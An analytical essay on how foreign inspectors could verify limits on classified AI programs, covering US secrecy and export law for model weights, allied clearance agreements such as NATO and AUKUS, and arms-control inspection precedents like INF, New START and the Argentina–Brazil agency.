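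Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 punishes officials who disclose protected information without lawful authority. Disclosure as part of an official's duty is lawful, so ministers could authorise disclosure to inspectors without changing the act. Parliament would probably still have to give inspectors a right to enter private buildings. Russia's 1993 law on state secrets lets the government transfer secrets to another state after an interagency commission gives its opinion. In all three countries, the law leaves the decision mostly to the executive.

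### Whether model weights have a category like Restricted Data

No public American law gives model weights their own secrecy category, which affects how much of an AI program the President could open to inspection without going to Congress.

Restricted Data is unusual because the law defines it by subject. It covers "all data" on the listed nuclear matters, no matter who produced the data, so information can be secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Lawyers call this "born secret". In 1979 the government used this rule to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer had no clearance and had relied largely on public sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court settled whether the rule was constitutional.

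Under ordinary classification, by contrast, an authorised official has to decide that particular information is secret. According to Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, only the President, the Vice President, designated agency heads and officials to whom they have delegated the power can do this. The 1995 classification order, reproduced by GovInfo, also limited classification to information "owned by, produced by or for, or … under the control of" the United States government, and the order that replaced it in 2009 kept the same limit.

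If a company trains a model for its own customers, the weights are not classified, however dangerous the model may be. If the Pentagon trains a copy of that model on classified reports, officials can classify the copy. An inspector could then need completely different permission to see each set of weights, even if the two are almost the same size and run on identical chips. A model that a weapons laboratory trained on secret bomb simulations would probably contain Restricted Data, which would put it under the strictest rules.

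Government actions in 2026 have not changed this. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, orders a plan for high-security AI computing facilities and offers companies help with vetting their staff. Its public text creates no new kind of secret, but it also calls for a classified annex. An executive order the same month introduced the term "covered frontier model". According to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones qualify, but the framework for developers is voluntary and has no mandatory licensing.

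For unclassified weights, the government has relied on export control. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) describes how, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and ended its own foreign staff's access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Under the ordinary export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so an inspector who read unclassified model code might also need a licence.

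Congress could create a "born secret" category for model weights. A category as broad as the nuclear one would make inspection harder, since it might cover technical records that inspectors need. A narrow category might help. The NRC can be less strict with other classified information partly because Restricted Data is always off limits. An AI law could similarly bar inspectors permanently from seeing weights and training methods, but give them access to chip counts, cabling and running times.

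### What would have to change

The United States restricts a foreign inspector's access to a classified AI program through several separate controls rather than a single law, and different people can lift them.

| Information in the program | Who can approve showing it now | What a treaty inspection would need |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified weights or code under export control | Commerce or State Department | A licence, or an exemption for inspectors |
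| Classified military information | Defense Department, within the National Disclosure Policy | A standing exception for inspections under the treaty |
| Intelligence, including models trained on it | Director of National Intelligence | A similar exception, or a way to keep it out of sight |
| Secrets supplied by an ally | The ally | The ally's written consent |
| Restricted Data | The President, under the Atomic Energy Act | A special nuclear agreement, or a way to keep it out of sight |

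Sharing the nuclear data in the last row is more feasible than the IAEA rules suggest. In 1994 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act to let the President share Restricted Data with another country when this is necessary to verify a treaty. The United States then tried to negotiate an agreement with Russia to exchange such data, but the talks lapsed in 1995. Keeping nuclear data off any computer an inspector will examine would be far simpler.

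Criminal law also allows an American official to give classified information to a representative of a foreign government if the President or the head of the official's agency has specifically authorised it. Knowingly doing so without that authorisation is a crime. The treaty's rules would have to provide the authorisation in writing, in enough detail that an escort knows exactly what an inspector may see.

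Monitoring equipment left on the site could conflict with NSPM-11, which directs agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or modify it without the government's approval. A camera pointed at a rack would not break this rule, but firmware that pauses a chip to record its work might, if the rival had helped to write it. The President would have to revise the memorandum or insist that the equipment be unable to interfere with the chips.

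Most of these controls come from executive orders, regulations and agency policy, so a President could probably open much of a classified AI program to inspectors without a new statute, at least on government property. The next President could reverse that just as easily. A rival that had adjusted its military plans to the agreement would want something more durable, most obviously a treaty with an implementing act. The treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and the act would have to pass both houses. Congress could use either one to restore the exclusion for military sites that it wrote in 2006.

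## Reciprocal clearances between allies: NATO, AUKUS and bilateral security agreements

British and Australian officers routinely see American secrets using clearances from their own governments, which the United States has agreed to recognise. American law does not let foreign citizens hold American security clearances, so if a foreign inspector enters a classified AI program with a clearance, it will probably be one recognised in the same way.

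### How one government relies on another's vetting

The legal basis is a security agreement. Australia and the United States signed theirs on 25 June 2002, to replace looser arrangements that dated from 1950 and 1962. A committee of the Parliament of Australia reviewed it that year and described its contents article by article. Under this agreement, an ally's national gets to see a secret in roughly these steps:

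1. The two governments match their classification levels. Australia then had four levels and the United States three, so American officials agreed to treat Australian "Restricted" material as their own "Confidential".
2. The visitor's own government vets the visitor and grants the clearance, using criteria set out in the agreement.
3. That government's embassy sends the host a request with the details of the visit, and the host receives an assurance of the visitor's clearance.
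4. The host decides whether the visitor needs the information for an official task.
5. Afterwards, the visitor's government must protect the information as strictly as its own secrets of the same level and use it only for the purpose for which the host gave it. It may not pass the information to anyone else without the host's written consent, a rule called originator consent.

The host accepts the other government's word that the visitor can be trusted, without interviewing the visitor's neighbours or checking the visitor's debts itself. It has little assurance beyond the relationship between the two countries. Australian officials told the committee that the agreement had no formal monitoring, although security staff on both sides were in regular contact. If an Australian leaks an American secret, Australia investigates, chooses the penalty and tells the United States what it has done. The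 two governments must settle any dispute through talks and may not take it to a court or tribunal.

They also made an exception for federal legislators, who could keep seeing classified information under each country's existing practice. In Australia, that practice didn't require a clearance. A treaty can therefore waive the clearance for people whose office makes vetting awkward, and a similar waiver might be useful for inspectors.

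A security agreement protects only the information a government chooses to share. It gives no one a right to examine classified programs, so an inspection agreement would have to add that right.

### An Australian engineer at an American AI cluster

Suppose the United States and several allies agree to limit the size of training runs, and Australia sends an engineer to check a classified American cluster (a group of chips connected to work as one computer). She has an Australian Secret clearance, and the cluster is classified at the equivalent American level. The Australian embassy in Washington sends a request for her visit, and the Pentagon accepts it.

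A cleared inspector from an allied country may still be unable to see most of the records. American agencies mark some classified information NOFORN, meaning they will not release it to any foreign national, whatever their clearance. Someone would have to change the marking or prepare a version she could see. That should be fairly easy for a chip count but harder for a usage log, which might show which intelligence agency was running which job.

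Secrets from other countries are a harder problem. Suppose the Pentagon trained a model on the cluster using both British and American intelligence reports. The United States would need Britain's consent before showing the British reports to an Australian. An official can remove the British pages from a paper file but not from model weights, because training blends all the documents into the same set of numbers. Britain and every other country whose reports went into the model could therefore reasonably claim a say over who examines any of it.

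The engineer's own report raises the same difficulty because it will contain American classified information. Australia cannot show it to Japan, for example, without American consent, even if Japan is also a party to the agreement. If she finds an illegal training run, the United States can lawfully stop Australia from giving the evidence to the other parties. This would be a serious flaw in an inspection system, but negotiators could fix it by having every host consent in advance to the release of a short verdict. The details would remain secret, so the other allies would have to decide how far to trust Australia's judgement.

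### NATO's common rules

NATO applies much the same procedure to all its members, so they do not have to negotiate separate terms for the alliance's secrets. In an agreement signed in Brussels on 6 March 1997, each member promised to clear its own nationals before they saw anything classified Confidential or above, and not to disclose shared secrets outside NATO without the originator's consent. NATO's security policy, whose modern form dates from June 2002, sets detailed rules and common classification levels, from NATO Restricted to Cosmic Top Secret.

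The Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing II*, written for Americans who handle NATO information, requires a briefing on the particular type of information, as well as the usual clearance and need to know. Anyone from outside NATO needs the originator's approval to see it, given through the appropriate NATO committee. An inspector who discovered a violation would therefore probably not get permission to tell a non-member within a few days.

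The NATO Office of Security also sends staff to check how members protect the alliance's secrets, which is a modest precedent for allowing foreign inspectors into classified buildings. However, their job is to examine locks, registers and procedures, not to find out whether the country is secretly building something.

Reciprocal clearances are only as reliable as the weakest vetting in the alliance. Herman Simm, who ran security at Estonia's defence ministry and was responsible for its clearances and NATO secrets, was spying for Russia. An Estonian court sentenced him in 2009 to twelve and a half years in prison. Even an agreement between allies therefore carries some risk that information about an AI program will leak to a rival. That risk is probably acceptable for a chip count but much less so for model weights.

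### AUKUS and the secrets of submarine reactors

AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021, shows that allies can make special arrangements to share secrets they consider too valuable for the ordinary rules. Its first project is to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The United States had previously shared the reactor technology only with Britain, under a 1958 agreement.

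Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States first signed a treaty on exchanging naval nuclear propulsion information in Canberra on 22 November 2021, and it took effect in February 2022. The UK Government's *UK Australia USA Agreement Exchange Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information* (2024) contains the text. A broader agreement of 5 August 2024, which also covers reactors and fuel, has replaced that treaty. It entered into force on 17 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), and runs until the end of 2075.

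The 2024 text is in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement among the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2024). It matches the most sensitive material by label: what the United States calls Restricted Data, Britain calls ATOMIC and Australia calls SOUTHERN APEX. Its security annex is stricter than the 2002 agreement in several ways:

- A clearance is not enough. A designated agency must investigate each person and separately approve access to propulsion secrets.
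- Before a visit, the visitor's agency must confirm in writing which categories of propulsion information the person is eligible to see.
- Each government must show the others the criteria it uses to approve people, and tell them about significant changes.
- Computers that hold the secrets must meet the requirements of the American naval reactor program, even in Australia.
- Security officials from each country may examine the others' procedures at first hand.

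An allied AI agreement could copy most of this. Governments could create a special category for weights and training methods, with its own approval and a short list of eligible people. Inspectors with ordinary clearances could still see the chips and cables. The Australian engineer would then need the special approval only if the rule she was checking concerned the model itself.

The propulsion agreement also extends its restrictions to information that "results from or is derived from" what the governments exchange. If allies adopted the same wording for AI, weights trained on shared secrets would clearly be subject to the same restrictions as the secrets themselves. This would settle the legal question about the British intelligence reports, but with the answer that makes an inspector's work hardest.

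An AUKUS government may not give the material to a citizen of a fourth country, or to an international body, unless all three governments agree in writing. It needs another government's written consent even to show a partner's information to a citizen of one of the other two countries, such as a British engineer working in Australia.

The part of the AUKUS agreement most relevant to inspection concerns the IAEA, which has to check that Australia does not divert the submarines' fuel to weapons. The three governments agreed to protect propulsion secrets from the IAEA and to ensure that Australia could give the agency whatever other information and access it needed. Australia must conclude a special arrangement with the IAEA before it receives any nuclear material, and all three governments must first agree that the arrangement protects the secrets.

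The allies thus agreed to share the reactor design with one another and withhold it from international inspectors. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's text does not specify how the IAEA will check reactors whose design it may not see, and leaves the method to written procedures. If allies pooled classified AI work on these terms, an American president who later wanted to admit Chinese or international inspectors might also need consent from London and Canberra.

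### The export exemption and joint military AI

Pillar II, the second part of AUKUS, covers joint work on other advanced military technology, including AI. *AUKUS States Advance Their Partnership* (2025), a note published for the American Society of International Law, links this work to looser export controls. Because those controls also apply to foreigners inside the United States, even a cleared Australian may need a licence to see military technical data there.

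The State Department issued a licence exemption for the three AUKUS countries on 20 August 2024 and made it final in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), published on 30 December 2025. The current text, in eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, removes the licence requirement for transfers of defence articles and services, subject to conditions. Both parties must be "authorized users" in one of the three countries, as the State Department explains, and the exemption does not apply to anything on an Excluded Technology List. According to GovInfo, the 2024 rule also allowed transfers of classified items to certain dual nationals in Britain and Australia, whose second citizenship might otherwise have been an obstacle.

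The exemption could save the Australian engineer months of waiting for a licence, if her employer is an authorised user and the data is not on the excluded list. It would not give her a clearance or a need to know. It would also have little effect on ordinary commercial AI chips and models, which generally come under the Commerce Department's separate export rules.

The allies have already exchanged some military AI. In a trial in England in April 2023, British, Australian and American teams used a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles to look for military targets. The teams swapped AI models and retrained some of them while the drones were in the air. In December 2023, the three countries' defence ministers said they would use common AI algorithms on their P-8A patrol aircraft to process data from sonar buoys. NATO bought its own version of the Pentagon's Maven platform in 2025.

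These projects show that allied engineers can handle one another's military models without a new approach to secrecy. But each time, the owner chose what to share, and it chose things it wanted its partners to use. An inspector also has to be able to request systems that the owner chose not to share.

### Allied testing of AI models

Britain and the United States also agreed in April 2024 that their AI safety institutes would cooperate on testing AI models. The institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December 2024. They checked the models for abilities that might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, among other things. The British body, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, was still testing unreleased American models in 2026.

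This is the closest that allied governments have publicly come to assessing one another's advanced AI, and it works reasonably well. British officials have examined some of American companies' most valuable products before their public release, and the companies have continued to take part.

There is no public record of the institute testing a classified American system. A secret test could have happened, since both governments would have good reason not to announce it. The published tests covered commercial models from companies that took part voluntarily. The testers mostly questioned the models and had no right to enter a data centre. Their findings would also be of little use in assessing a copy of the same model that the Pentagon had later trained on intelligence reports.

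Even this cooperation depends on American permission. The short-lived export order of June 2026 on two of Anthropic's models, as written, would also have applied to British government testers. An inspection agreement would need a firmer promise of access.

### Why the model fails between rivals

Now suppose the engineer is Chinese. The Chinese government investigates her, finds her reliable and sends the US government a certificate. The certificate may be accurate, but it shows only that the Chinese government trusts her. The more loyal she is to China, the better she will do in Chinese vetting, and the more the Pentagon will worry about her.

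The United States could insist on vetting a Chinese inspector itself. China would probably refuse, because American investigators would learn about her debts, relatives and private life, which an intelligence service could use to try to recruit her. The vetting would also be of little use, because it is meant to find hidden loyalties and her loyalty to China would already be known.

A foreign inspector's job is to report to her own government. The United States expects Australia to use what its inspectors report in ways that are acceptable to Washington. A Chinese inspector could not credibly promise to withhold anything from her government, particularly since China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support intelligence work. Penalties would not help either. Under the 2002 agreement between the United States and Australia, the visitor's own government punishes leaks,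 but under the same arrangement with China, that government would benefit from the leaks it was supposed to punish.

The model might extend partly beyond allies, because security agreements also exist outside formal alliances. NATO has one with Australia, which is not a member. The text published by the Parliament of Australia makes the NATO Office of Security responsible for protection on one side and an Australian defence agency on the other. The United States signed one with Ireland, a militarily neutral country, on 31 January 2003, according to the Irish Treaty Series' *Agreement Between The Government of The United States of America* (2006). These cases show that such agreements don't require a treaty of alliance, but they don't show that trust is unnecessary, because neither involves a government that the other side fears.

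South Korea and Japan, which had a bitter history but a common worry about North Korea, signed an agreement on sharing military intelligence in November 2016. In August 2019, during a dispute over trade and wartime labour, South Korea announced that it would end the agreement, and it suspended that decision only hours before it was due to take effect. An AI inspection system that either government could end in this way might collapse during a dispute, when both sides would most want it.

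NATO's dealings with Russia were narrower still. Russia joined NATO's Partnership for Peace, a cooperation program for non-members, in 1994, and its troops served alongside NATO's in Bosnia from 1996. By the end of 2011, the two sides had also built a system for exchanging air traffic data, with centres in Warsaw and Moscow, so that each could quickly spot a hijacked aircraft near the border. Each side sent the other selected data but did not give the other's cleared staff access to its military computers.

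NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in April 2014, after Russia seized Crimea. In October 2021, NATO expelled eight members of Russia's mission, describing them as undeclared intelligence officers. Any host would expect some of a rival's inspectors to be intelligence officers too, regardless of their clearance certificates.

### What allied inspectors could do

Allies could probably use reciprocal clearances to verify an agreement among themselves. Australia, Britain and the United States, for example, might each agree to test every military AI model for certain dangerous abilities before using it, and to let cleared engineers from the other two countries check that it had done so. They already have the clearances, the secure channels and some experience of sharing models. They would need to add a right of access, a rule for models trained on a third country's secrets, and advance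 consent to publish the inspectors' conclusions.

It is less certain that anyone would believe those verdicts. Australia depends on the United States for submarines, and either country can end the propulsion agreement with a year's notice. An Australian government that found a Pentagon violation would have strong reasons to raise it quietly or not at all. Using inspectors from several allies would help a little, since one might be willing to object, but most American allies depend on Washington for something.

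China would have even less reason to accept an Australian inspector's word about an American base. It would see the inspection as a close American ally vouching for the United States, which would be largely accurate. Russian inspectors in Chinese data centres would be no more convincing to the United States.

Allies could still help prepare for inspections by a rival. From 2000, Britain and the United States worked together on ways to monitor nuclear warheads without exposing their design, and they rehearsed some of them at real weapons facilities. Cleared British or Australian engineers could similarly play Chinese inspectors at a classified American AI cluster, try to learn more than the rules allowed, and then tell the Pentagon what they had learned.

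## Inspectors from the rival state, admitted without clearance

The Pentagon would not trust a Chinese clearance, but the United States has admitted inspectors from a hostile government without requiring an American one. Soviet officers monitored the gate of a missile plant in Utah for years, and Russian teams later counted warheads on American missiles. The two governments agreed by treaty what the inspectors could see, and the host arranged each visit to hide the rest.

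### How often rivals have inspected each other

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) counts 99 verification mechanisms in a database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015, kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, 58 (95%) were party-on-party, meaning that nationals of each state inspected the other. In agreements with more than two members, the share was 53%, and international bodies did the rest.

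*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), a second article from the same event, also gives 95%. It attributes the 99 mechanisms to 33 treaties, while Chennery and colleagues give 31 agreements, but this difference does not affect the percentages.

These figures record the provisions governments agreed to, but give little evidence of which ones worked. A provision that nobody used counts as much as one that exposed a violation. Detailed treaties also contribute more mechanisms than brief ones, so a few American-Soviet treaties probably account for much of the bilateral total. Still, the count is good evidence that two hostile governments can accept each other's inspectors.

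In a challenge inspection, one party asks to visit a suspected site outside the routine schedule. International bodies carried out 9 of the 13 in the database, although they were responsible for only 21% of all mechanisms. Thirteen is a small number, but Chennery and colleagues also found that these bodies usually had access to broader areas, while rivals inspecting each other concentrated on particular items.

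Counting the chips in a declared data centre is an inspection of items, a kind of inspection rivals have long experience with. Looking for an undeclared data centre on a military base is a search of an area, and there is much less precedent for letting a rival do that.

### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile. The factory at Votkinsk, a closed city, had assembled SS-20s and continued to assemble the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles' first stages looked alike, and their containers and railcars were similar, so the Soviet Union could have shipped a banned missile in a permitted missile's container.

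*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union could each keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other country, day and night, for up to 13 years. The first 24 Americans reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, the same day. The inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter but could not go inside.

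When a railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile left Votkinsk, the Americans could weigh it, measure it and scan it with an imaging device. The scan showed the length and diameter of the missile in its container. An SS-20 had two stages and an SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. Eight times a year, the Americans could also pick a container at random and have the Soviets open its end.

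Eight openings were unlikely to catch a single hidden missile. If the plant had shipped 80 containers in a year and one had held an SS-20, the openings alone would have had a 10% chance of finding it. If ten had held SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 67%. The openings were therefore mainly a check on the scanner, which covered every suspicious railcar.

The host also had to make sure that nothing could bypass the gate. According to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the rules banned open underground passages out of the plant and required advance notice before helicopters or cranes came in. The monitors had their own power supply.

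The inspectors at Magna had much less to find, because the United States made no missile that resembled a banned one. It opened the plant for the sake of reciprocity. The plant belonged to Hercules, a private company that had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. An American AI company with a military contract could likewise have Chinese inspectors stationed at its gate in exchange for American inspectors at a facility in China.

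For decades the Soviet Union had refused on-site inspection because it feared that the inspectors would be spies, according to an article in The American Conservative. The INF rules didn't remove that risk, but they limited what a spy could learn at Votkinsk mostly to the size, weight and number of missiles leaving the plant, much of which the Americans needed to know anyway.

The arrangement survived some difficulties, including the collapse of the Soviet Union. In March 1990, during an argument about how to operate the new imaging equipment, the Soviets moved several missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans scan them. The two sides settled the argument and monitoring continued. The inspectors in Utah went home in 2001, according to Desert Fog's *Russian Inspection Station*, a local history page.

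Monitoring one factory reveals nothing about the others. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, which a company in another city had developed. The evidence came from American intelligence, since inspections under the treaty had ended 13 years earlier. The United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspectors at the gate of one data centre would likewise learn nothing about a second one elsewhere.

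### What New START let an inspector do

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Unlike the monitors at Votkinsk, its inspectors entered working missile, submarine and bomber bases. Each side could make 18 visits a year. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, ten could be Type One inspections, which checked the host's declared figures and counted the warheads on a chosen missile. The other eight were Type Two inspections, which covered undeployed weapons.

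Each government proposed a list of named inspectors, and the other accepted or refused them, a procedure called designation. The *Annex on Inspection Activities* also let a host withdraw its acceptance later if it established that an inspector was under criminal indictment in the host country, had a conviction, had once been expelled or had broken the inspection rules. The inspecting state then had to recall the person promptly. For aircrew, the host only had to decide that someone was unacceptable.

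Designation is the closest thing to vetting in this system. The host uses it to keep out people it knows to be troublesome, but does not certify that anyone on the list is trustworthy.

The host could not arrest an inspector who misbehaved. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol*, from the 1991 START treaty, gave inspectors the same personal inviolability as diplomats, and New START followed the same approach. Without this protection, a host could have threatened an inspector who was about to report a violation. But because the host could not rely on punishment to protect its secrets, it had to control what inspectors carried and where they stood.

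The annex does this in great detail:

- Inspectors travelled only where the escort allowed, wore civilian clothes and badges, and had to include at least two people who spoke the host's language.
- The host examined their equipment on arrival and could impound anything that might serve a purpose unconnected with the inspection.
- Personal electronics were not allowed in use at the site.
- Inspectors brought their own tape measures, seals and neutron detectors, while the host supplied the camera and the satellite receivers.
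- If a question arose about an object or building, the escort photographed it from an angle that both sides had agreed. Both sides signed the prints.

Every missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifier, which inspectors could read from a spot the escort chose. They compared it with the list the host had already supplied. A measurement within 3% of the declared figure counted as a match.

Negotiators limited the inspectors' neutron detectors as well as the inspectors themselves. Inspectors used the detectors to check that an object the host called non-nuclear really was. Neutron counts can do that without recording the details of a warhead's design. For the Russian set, the annex even specified the software, which could only search for neutrons above the background level or count them for a fixed time.

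### Covered objects

The most delicate part of a visit was counting warheads without seeing what they looked like. The host could put a cover over each warhead on the opened missile, and the inspectors counted the covers.

A cover can also hide a violation, so the treaties needed rules for covers. Under START, the escort would partly lift an object's cover, or remove it if necessary, while inspectors watched from a place the escort had chosen, according to the U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol*. The inspection of that object ended if they could see that the treaty did not limit it. If they could not tell, they had the right to further checks.

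According to a statement on a U.S. Department of Defense website, the cover for the SS-25's warhead required extra measurements, a closer visual check and seals to confirm that it was fitted the same way as at an earlier demonstration. A loose cover could have hidden an additional warhead and a tight one might have revealed the shape of the real one, so the two governments first agreed on a cover that did neither. Inspectors then only had to confirm that they were looking at the same cover.

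Managed access works best in cases like this one, where inspectors can get the evidence they need without seeing the secret. They needed to count the warheads, and a piece of fabric hid the design while still letting them do so.

### How New START ended

The system seems to have worked while it lasted. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems for nuclear arms, including those of the INF Treaty, START and New START, though some violations could have gone undetected. He credits the whole system, including satellites and intelligence, so the record does not show what the inspectors would have achieved alone.

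But the inspections depended on politics. They stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The New START Agreement* reports that in January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach for refusing to admit inspectors. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, saying Russia could not allow Americans to inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine.

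New START expired on 5 February 2026, with nothing to replace it. Donald Trump had rejected Putin's offer to keep observing its limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his administration wanted a new agreement that included China. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, saw no grounds yet for early disarmament talks, according to Russian state outlet RT's *Рябков* (2026). As of December, no negotiations were under way.

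An AI agreement between the United States and China would start with less shared experience, because the two countries have never had a treaty of this kind. But China has exchanged military inspectors with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours under a 1997 agreement on troops near their borders, so it does not reject such visits in principle.

New START also shows the danger of relying on a single kind of check. After inspections stopped in 2020, the United States could still watch Russian missile silos by satellite, but it could no longer count the warheads on a particular missile. If inspections of AI data centres stopped, satellites would still show the buildings, but the inspecting state would soon know very little about the chips inside.

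### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil went further than the United States and Russia by creating a joint agency to organise inspections of each other. In the 1970s and 1980s both countries had military governments and nuclear programs that international inspections did not fully cover. Each suspected the other might build a bomb. After civilians returned to power, the two presidents began visiting each other's sensitive sites. José Sarney of Brazil toured Argentina's once-secret enrichment plant in 1987, and Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina visited a Brazilian navy enrichment site in 1988.

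In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), under which each country's inspectors examine the other's plants. Most of the inspectors work for national nuclear bodies and join ABACC for particular missions. They therefore know the technology well, and each country has people who have been inside the other's plants. That December, an agreement with the IAEA added a second set of inspectors, who work alongside ABACC but must reach their own conclusions.

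The inspectors formally act for a joint agency, but this is still inspection by a rival. The agency gives them a common rulebook and keeps a permanent staff, so a quarrel between the two governments does not have to stop every visit. For AI, the jointly governed secretariat proposed in War on the Rocks could do much the same for American and Chinese inspectors.

The most useful episode for thinking about secret AI work is the dispute over Brazil's uranium enrichment plant at Resende. The plant uses centrifuges, which are fast-spinning machines, to raise the share of the uranium isotope that reactors and bombs use. Brazil said its centrifuges contained valuable technology of its own. As the plant neared completion in 2004, Brazil put panels in front of them and would not let IAEA inspectors look behind. Critics suspected Brazil was hiding the origin of the design, or perhaps something worse.

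The two sides reached a compromise late that year. The centrifuges stayed hidden behind panels, but inspectors got a better view of the pipes and valves around them and could measure the uranium going in and coming out. They had already done inspections with similar panels in place at the Brazilian navy's smaller enrichment site. The plant opened in 2006.

Inspectors can check a hidden centrifuge because uranium does not disappear. Suppose the plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains 0.711% of the useful isotope. It produces P kilograms of reactor fuel at 4% and W kilograms of waste at 0.3%. Both the total mass and the mass of the useful isotope must balance:

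P + W = 1,000

4P + 0.3W = 0.711 × 1,000

The plant should produce about 111 kilograms of fuel and 889 kilograms of waste. If it delivers only 100 kilograms of fuel and the rest does not turn up in the waste or the machines, some uranium is missing. Inspectors can also sample the fuel to confirm that it is enriched to 4%, far below the level needed for a bomb. They can do all this without knowing how the centrifuges work.

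Panels are tolerable only when inspectors can see everything that passes behind them. If Brazil had used a hidden pipe to feed undeclared uranium through the covered machines, the accounts for its declared uranium would still have balanced. This is why seeing the pipes mattered so much in 2004.

This success is a limited precedent for AI inspections. By 1991 Brazil and Argentina both wanted to end their competition, and neither had a nuclear arsenal to protect. The dispute over Resende was also mainly between Brazil and the IAEA, so it does not show how Argentina would have reacted if it had still feared a Brazilian bomb. The United States and China are in a far more serious contest over AI, and each would be protecting programs it was already using.

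### Buildings and chips

Much of this practice would transfer to the hardware in a secret AI data centre. A Chinese inspector could stand where the escort chose and read the serial number of an American chip, much as a Russian inspector read the identifier on a missile. The host could cover screens and labels, supply the camera and take the photographs.

| Practice in missile inspections | Equivalent at an AI data centre | What is different |
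|---|---|---|
| Reading identifiers on missiles | Reading serial numbers on chips | There may be tens of thousands |
| Weighing and scanning large vehicles | Checking deliveries and removals | A chip fits in a briefcase |
| Stopping weapons from leaving before a visit | Stopping equipment from leaving | The host can delete a job in seconds |
| Covering warheads and counting the covers | Covering screens and labels | A rack looks the same whatever it computes |
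| Neutron detectors with fixed functions | Power or network meters with fixed functions | Detailed readings may reveal data |

Gate monitoring is more practical than the size of a chip suggests, because one smuggled chip hardly matters. At the speed assumed for the imaginary base with 20,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year needs about 7,900 chips. If each server holds eight, the host has to smuggle in nearly 1,000 servers, or about three a day for a year. Inspectors at the gate would have a good chance of noticing smuggling on that scale, even if they missed many individual servers. But they would have to search far more vehicles than the American team at Votkinsk, which could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile.

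The host would find it harder to decide what equipment to allow. It could impound any device that might serve another purpose, but that describes almost any modern electronic device. The missile treaties let inspectors bring only simple tools and required the host to provide some of the others. Inspectors at a data centre could use paper lists and the host's camera and single-function meter. They would still need a way to test the meter, perhaps by first connecting it to a machine whose readings both sides knew.

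The rules would also need frequent changes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that chemical weapons have hardly changed since the 1990s, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. New START's procedure for replacing inspection tools might help. The inspecting state needed the host's agreement to replace any tool. It listed an identical replacement in its notice of the inspection, but a tool with a different purpose or different characteristics had to go to the two sides' joint commission. An AI agreement could use the same procedure, as long as the commission met often and neither side could use it to block every new tool.

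Baker is cautiously optimistic about such inspections. He argues that states have accepted comparable risks before, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and countries hosting nuclear inspections tolerated inspectors close to sensitive material. He notes that the two countries inspected intermediate-range missiles before the more important long-range ones. An AI agreement might similarly begin with commercial data centres and extend to military ones once both sides had learned how to run a visit. But his optimism depends on preparation, above all on secure ways to check chips without exposing their data.

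### Why a computation is different

An inspector can learn a missile's size, weight and location without learning how it works. A computation has no size, weight or location that would help identify it, so the racks in a data hall look the same to an inspector whether or not the chips are training a forbidden model.

The method from Resende does not solve this problem, because inspectors cannot account for data, as they can for uranium, by comparing what enters a facility with what leaves it. A host can copy a model and send the copy out through a cable, and the original will still be there. Measuring electricity would not show what the chips computed, since the power leaves the building as heat whatever they compute. Chip time is the closest equivalent to uranium, but accounting for it depends on usage logs, and a rival inspector cannot tell by looking at the chips whether the logs are true.

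The host cannot cover the secret part of a model and let the inspector examine the rest, because checking the records of a training run means handling the weights, code and data themselves. Unlike a missile, a training method is something an engineer can memorize and take home.

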